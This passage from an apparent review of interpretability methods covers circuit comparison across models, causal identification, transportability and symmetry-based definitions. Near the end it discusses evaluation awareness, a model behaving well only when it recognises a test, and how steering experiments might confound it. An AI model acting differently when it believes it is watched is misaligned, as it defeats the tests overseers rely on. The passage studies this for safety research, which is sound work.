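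He also examined six pretrained language models, from GPT-2 small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. In each, a single direction in the later layers controlled whether a verb was singular or plural. For "The key next to the cabinets", flipping this direction in one model lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. The models' positions along these directions correlated at 0.62 to 0.94 across families. This is strong evidence that all six use such a direction. However, any model that chooses the right verb has to represent the subject's number somewhere before its output, so finding the direction in all six is little evidence of how they work out which noun is the subject.

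Schiffman's results on the indirect-object task come closer to describing the computation itself. He found cores at the repeated name and at the end of the sentence, and fitted a linear map from the first to the second. When he swapped the first core between sentences, a model's own map predicted 77% of the resulting change in the second on average. A map transferred from another model predicted 60%, and one transferred with the models' activations deliberately mismatched predicted 0%. The models therefore seem to share a relation between the two steps as well as the information at each step. Schiffman thinks necessity, sufficiency and control are not enough to describe a mechanism fully.

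### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

To tell whether similarities between networks come from a shared algorithm or from the task itself, researchers need networks known to solve the same task in different ways. Sun and Toneva (2026) built a test with such networks in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. Their method estimates whether two models share an interpretation without requiring anyone to specify it.

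The method makes variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. It then tests whether a model's internal representations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. The score, called congruity, is 0 if the model's own variant is closer every time, and 1 if each is closer half the time, which means the two models can't be told apart by similarity. If its own variant is closer in 150 of 200 comparisons, the score is 0.5.

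Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first and two count instead. They turned each program into 100 transformers with different weights and architectures, all at least 96% accurate. The average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. All 600 networks do the same task, so congruity must reflect something about how they solve it, at least for programs written by hand.

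The evidence from real language models is less clear. On the indirect-object task, average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families. But every comparison between supposedly different algorithms was also a comparison between families, which differ in training data and other respects. Comparing two models from the same family that use different algorithms would help rule out this confound. Two pairs from different families also scored unexpectedly high, for reasons Sun and Toneva could not establish.

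The scores also need a baseline for each use. When Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 predicting ordinary text with the same model naming parts of speech, congruity was 0.48, slightly higher than between two sorting programs. The method changes only components outside the circuit, so someone has to find the circuit first. If several circuits fit equally well, as in the XOR networks, the score could depend on which one is chosen.

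### When rival explanations make the same predictions

Méloux and colleagues also consider the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. On this view, if people want explanations to predict or control a network, any explanation that helps them do this well is good enough. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. Méloux and colleagues say that Wu and colleagues partly relied on this view when they replied to Makelov and colleagues, arguing that explanations found by distributed alignment search are still useful for predicting and changing what a model does.

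The reply is convincing when the rival explanations make the same predictions about everything someone wants to know. If neuron R only receives values that real inputs produce, its output is the same whether it computes "P or Q" or copies P. The difference would matter only to someone who planned to set P to 0 and Q to 1.

People who interpret networks often plan to change them, and explanations that predict the same output for every input can predict different effects from a change. For example, the clock and pizza algorithms give the same answers to all 3,481 sums. An engineer who wanted to shrink the network by removing all but one of its circles would need to know which algorithm it used, because with only one circle, the pizza algorithm can't distinguish between the sums of numbers that are opposite each other on that circle.

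## Which standard should decide: causal identification, symmetry or usefulness

Researchers disagree about what to require of a finding when several explanations fit the same network. Some call a finding valid only if it rules out rival explanations. Others ask whether an explanation still holds under certain transformations, whether anything is stable at some level of description, or whether the finding helps people do a task.

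### Stating what the evidence identifies

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, the position paper that applied Pearl's three levels to refusal, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to state an estimand, an intervention class and an equivalence class with every claim. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question, such as the average drop in accuracy on film reviews after someone removes the sentiment direction. The intervention class is the set of manipulations needed to measure that quantity. The equivalence class contains all the hypotheses that the evidence can't distinguish.

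The members of the equivalence class depend on what researchers can do to the model. Similarly, two iron filings look and weigh the same even if only one is magnetised, and it takes a magnet to tell them apart.

Some purposes, such as editing activations, need a smaller equivalence class of decompositions than others, such as classification. Suppose an activation encodes the loudness of speech and music, which are 3 and 1 in some recording. One decomposition has the coordinates 3 and 1, while another uses their sum and difference, 4 and 2, and reconstructs the activation just as well. A probe can read the loudness of speech from either, because half of 4 + 2 is 3. But setting the first coordinate to zero removes only the speech in the first decomposition, while in the second it changes speech to 1 and music to −1.

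One objection is that interpretability already works without such guarantees. Chess grandmasters have learned new concepts from a model's internals, and steering can make models refuse requests. Joshi and colleagues reply that these successes don't show where a method will stop working. For example, edits to a model's knowledge can revert when someone paraphrases the question. With an identifiability theorem, researchers at least know which assumption to check. One such theorem guarantees that SAEs trained on differences between paired texts recover the concepts that vary, up to order and scale, if the pairs are diverse enough. If sentiment and topic change together in every pair, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the SAE will separate them.

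The strength of this reply depends on how well we can check its assumptions. Nobody can list every concept that differs between two natural texts, so it is hard to confirm that the pairs are diverse enough. As Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, even a proof that a latent is unique doesn't show that the model computes with it.

### An audit of published claims

Joshi and colleagues also examined how well the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers matched the evidence. They assigned a level to each method and each claim. Probing counted as evidence of association and patching as evidence of intervention, while words such as "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" counted as counterfactual claims. Reporting a probing result as "the model encodes sentiment" would overstate it by two levels, and reporting a patching result as "the circuit" would overstate it by one.

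Of the 185 scorable claims, 99 (53.5%) could be read as stronger than the evidence, 76 by one level and 23 by two. The rate was 53.3% in abstracts and 52.9% elsewhere, so the limited space in abstracts doesn't explain it.

The percentage depends heavily on the coder. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main coding with some human oversight. When seven models, including Opus, repeated the coding with fixed instructions, their rates ranged from 34% to 66%, with Opus at 42%. Their agreement on each claim's level was 0.56, where 1 is perfect, below the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance. Fact-checking against the original papers covered only 43 claims. The sample was also not random, because the researchers chose papers to span the main methods.

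Another weakness is that the verbs are ambiguous. Many researchers use "encodes" informally to mean that a probe can decode something, and the checklist at the end of the same paper lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. On that reading, many of the two-level gaps could disappear. Joshi and colleagues tried a milder correction. They reclassified 12 claims that depended only on a definite article or a conventional verb, which lowered the overall rate to 47%.

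The auditors rightly warn against citing the rate of overly strong wording as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. For example, several groups have replicated the result of one paper whose wording the coders marked as too strong. The audit mainly shows that a reader can't tell from a verb like "encodes" what kind of experiment supports the claim.

### Which differences between contexts matter

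A causal result comes from particular prompts and a particular model. Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl developed a theory, called transportability, of when such a result carries over to a new population. The researcher draws a diagram of the causal relations and marks every variable that may behave differently in the new population. She then checks whether any of these differences can affect the outcome by a path that her measurements don't account for.

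In the simplest case, she can correct for the difference by reweighting:

effect in the new population = Σ_*z* (effect among cases of type *z*) × (share of type *z* in the new population).

Suppose removing a sentiment direction lowers accuracy by 40 points on short reviews and 10 points on long ones. If 80% of the original reviews are short, the average drop is 34 points. If a new collection has only 20% short reviews and differs in no other relevant way, a researcher can predict without a new experiment that the average drop there should be 16 points.

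In this example, the average effect falls by more than half, but the causal finding transfers exactly. Someone who required the same number in every context would have rejected the finding. Transportability refines Woodward's distinction between causation and stability by predicting which background changes should alter an effect and by how much.

Other differences need no correction. If an intervention sets an activation to a fixed value, it overrides whatever value the activation would have had in the new texts, so differences in that value don't matter. But the new texts could still affect the output by other routes, and the diagram has to include those routes.

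Transporting a finding about a language model to new prompts should be easier than transporting a finding about a medical treatment to a new city, because the model's weights stay the same, whereas patients elsewhere may respond differently for unknown reasons. But the researcher still has to know which properties of a prompt change the effect, and she needs data on each type of prompt. A different model has different weights, so applying the finding to it requires new experiments or a reason to think the relevant mechanism is the same.

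Joshi and colleagues think that unexamined assumptions of this kind explain many failures of model editing. They ask, as an open question, whether the theory can predict in advance which prompts an edit will affect. Interpretability researchers have hardly used transportability, so its value to them rests for now on the theory's clarity rather than on successful predictions.

### Transformations an explanation must survive

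*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines interpretability relative to the person who wants to understand the model. Suppose a model receives pictures of zeros and ones in various colours. It receives one picture as the numbers (0, 0) and outputs 1. A person translates the input as "not a one, not red" and the output as "even". She can get an answer either by translating the model's output or by translating its input and working out for herself that the digit is even. The model is interpretable to her if both methods give the same answer for every input, a condition called inference equivariance.

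Checking every input is usually impossible. Even a 10-by-10 image of black or white pixels has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible versions. That is far fewer than the number of atoms in the observable universe, contrary to the paper's claim, but still too many to check. If ten yes-or-no concepts contain everything relevant to the answer, there are only 1,024 combinations to check.

*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) turns this into four conditions. A symmetry here is a transformation that preserves some structure.

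| Condition | Requirement | What fails it, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Inference equivariance | Translating before or after the prediction gives the same answer | A model whose answers the user can't predict |
| Information invariance | A much smaller set of variables keeps everything relevant to the answer | Methods that score each part of the original input |
| Concept-closure invariance | A concept covers the same objects after translation | Decision trees that work on single pixels |
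| Structural invariance | The model has a form the user can reason about | SAEs, and concept-based models with an arbitrary network on top |

The last condition depends on the user. For example, a student who can reason only with formulas of the form *ax*₁ + *bx*₂ + *c* can't reproduce a model that computes XOR. In any such formula, the values for (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum as the values for (0, 1) and (1, 0), but for XOR the sums are 0 and 2. A researcher who can also use the term max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) can reproduce the model, because subtracting twice this term from *x*₁ + *x*₂ gives XOR on all four inputs.

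The main advantage of this approach is that researchers must name the admissible transformations before they test anything. Nozick left that choice to the progress of science, whereas here the user's concepts and ways of reasoning determine it.

Anyone who can do the sums can predict the outputs of both the clock network and the pizza network, so meeting the first condition is weak evidence about internal computation. Barbiero and colleagues agree that predicting outputs isn't enough, but their other conditions may not separate the two networks either, since a person who knows trigonometry can follow both algorithms.

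A translation can also be wrong without causing any prediction errors. In an example from the 2025 paper by Barbiero and colleagues, a model's internal concepts are labelled with the Latin words for zero and one, but the meanings are swapped. If someone translates the first as "one" and the second as "zero", all the predictions still match. More generally, the data may permit several translations, and choosing the right one requires additional information. The symmetry view therefore has the same identification problem that is central to Joshi and colleagues' view.

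Joshi and colleagues object that preferring symmetries humans understand encourages people to look only for what is easy to find. A model may rely on structure that matches no human concept, and a method that looks for familiar concepts will miss it. Barbiero and colleagues don't answer this directly, but they define interpretability relative to a user and allow for further symmetries. On their definition, a model with unfamiliar structure isn't yet interpretable to that user, just as XOR wasn't to the student. The chess grandmasters show that users can acquire new concepts. This is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it offers no way to find the unfamiliar structure, and a user who can test only a small share of inputs may never notice they have missed it.

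### Moving to a level that holds

Hu and colleagues treat the level of explanation as a hypothesis rather than letting the user fix it. A researcher begins with a candidate such as a neuron, a latent or a circuit, then asks whether the model uses the information in it, what role it plays and how the roles fit together. She then varies conditions such as the random seed, the task or the model's size, and looks for what stays the same. If the original candidate changes, she looks for a description at another level that stays the same, and goes through the questions again.

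An experiment on mice shows how a change in the level of description can be justified. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, the activity of neurons in a motor region on both sides of its brain predicts the movement. When Nuo Li and others briefly silenced one side, the activity was disturbed but quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, it had not recovered by the end of the wait. The first result counts against the idea that the plan depends on continuous activity in one side alone. Both results fit a description of the two sides as a coupled pair in which each can restore the other.

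An earlier paper, *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi et al., 2024), makes a similar proposal. It distinguishes what a model computes, the algorithm it uses, the basic operations in that algorithm and the components that carry them out. To complete "The capital of France is", for example, a model might raise the scores of words associated with France and of words associated with capitals, then choose the word with the highest combined score. The basic operation could be a lookup, performed by MLP blocks, that retrieves information associated with a pattern in the input. A good explanation should hold for facts about literature as well as geography, and for models of different sizes.

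Without further rules, researchers could defend almost any claim by moving between levels. A vague enough description of an algorithm fits every model that does the task. Barbiero and colleagues write that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable translation and user. Trying more levels also makes it more likely that one will look stable by accident. If a researcher tries five levels and each has an independent 5% chance of this, the chance that at least one does is 23%. Hu and colleagues say that the search needn't be exhaustive, but they give no rule for when to stop.

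Vilas and colleagues add two useful restrictions. The first is that a test should be severe, meaning that it would probably show the proposed mechanism to be false if it were. The second is that researchers who change their account at one level must revise it at the others, so someone who replaces a claim about particular heads with a claim about an algorithm still has to explain which components carry it out. The shared description of the clock and pizza networks did well on the first restriction, because its prediction about the number of circles could have failed.

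If an algorithm recurs across contexts while the attention heads that implement it change, replacing a claim about the heads with one about the algorithm can be justified, but the original claim has still failed.

### Judging by success on a task

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind has moved away from the goal of understanding models completely. Nanda (2025) argued in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* for judging research by proxy tasks that are measurable and connected to a concrete safety goal. He cited Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested), in which simple steering was more effective than complex methods in a Claude Sonnet model.

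This approach does not rely on description scores or reconstruction quality, which proved to be poor guides to what an SAE had found. A task with a checkable result lets researchers compare an elaborate method with a simple baseline. If the baseline does better, the elaborate method added nothing useful, however convincing its explanations looked.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the blog post that sets out the position, objected that the uses of the most important breakthroughs are almost impossible to foresee. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. This is a good reason to fund some research without an obvious application, but it doesn't help decide whether a finding is correct.

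Joshi and colleagues raise the more serious objection that success on a proxy task carries over to the real goal only if the task rules out internal explanations that would pass it but fail at the goal. The "living room" latent, for example, would have passed a proxy task that used only English.

Interventions can also fail to show which feature a neuron responds to. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model in whose training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron makes the model choose the masculine Spanish article for "the doctor". Changing the neuron changes the article, whether the neuron responds to doctors or to men. Either interpretation is good enough for someone who only wants to control the article in similar sentences. Someone checking for bias needs to know which is right, because only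 a neuron that responds to doctors would show that the model infers gender from a profession. Testing the neuron on sentences about female doctors or male nurses could show which it responds to.

Nanda spoke before this criticism appeared, but his position suggests answering it by choosing a task closer to the goal. If a detector has to work in French, researchers should test it in French. They don't need a theory of identification to do this, and the test can expose failures whose causes nobody had thought of. This answer is convincing when the real task is available for testing, but much less so for rare or future events, such as a kind of lie nobody has an example of. In those cases, researchers have to argue that the proxy resembles the goal in the respects that matter, which is the argument Joshi and colleagues want them to state.

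Suppose researchers studying evaluation awareness steer a model so that it stops mentioning that it is in a test, and it then behaves worse. They might conclude that it had been behaving well only because it recognised the test. But the steering might also reduce the model's caution directly, in which case the intervention created the bad behaviour. The model stops mentioning the test in both cases, so the steering's success at that task doesn't show which explanation is right. The researchers could check by steering along the same direction in conversations that the model already takes to be real. If it behaves worse there too, reduced awareness of testing can't be the whole explanation.

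How precise a finding has to be should therefore depend on its intended use, but success at that use in the tested cases doesn't show that the finding is precise enough for other cases. For example, the general truth direction was useful for detection but apparently harmful for steering, so an engineer would have learned very little if told only that it was valid, and not for which use.
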